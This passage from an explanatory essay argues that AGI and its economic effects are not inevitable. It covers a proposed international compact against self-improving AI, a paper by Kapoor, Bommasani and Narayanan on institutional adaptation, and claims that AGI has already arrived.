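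The compact is only a proposal and binds no other country. Burnham is particularly worried that AI may soon improve itself without human direction, and the compact would prevent that if it succeeded. It does not propose to prevent AGI, and would not necessarily do so, since a machine could do every human job and remain under human control. At the least, a head of government who seeks such an agreement does not believe that the future of AI is already settled.

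The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan challenge a different part of the case for inevitability. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast it has effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. A hospital that acquires an excellent diagnostic program, for example, still has to decide who checks its answers, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes.

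Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's view is compatible with the belief that AGI is coming, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But their view undermines the inference that once such a machine exists, the whole economy will be automated. Barnett and colleagues would answer that organisations that adapt slowly will lose to those that adapt fast. That is plausible for software companies, but courts, schools and hospitals have few competitors and change largely when voters and governments want them to. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient.

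### If AGI has already arrived

Agüera y Arcas, Huang, and Chen and colleagues all say that AGI already exists. If they are right, AGI was possible and nobody can now prevent its first appearance, but that does not mean it was inevitable. Nobody can now prevent the 1969 Moon landing either, but the US Congress could have refused to pay for it in 1961.

Anyone who thinks that AGI has arrived and still calls something inevitable must mean a later event, such as Mechanize's full automation, Harris's superintelligence, or a machine that meets a stricter definition of AGI. Each needs its own argument about motive, means and time. For example, a company might be eager to automate its accounts but have no wish to build a machine that could replace its directors.

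The arrival of AGI would not determine how widely people use it either. Governments could still limit where it operates and what it may decide, and companies could stop running a system that cost too much or did too much harm. OpenAI's chief scientist called for voluntary slowdowns on the day Huang announced that AGI was here, which makes sense only if people could still affect what came next.
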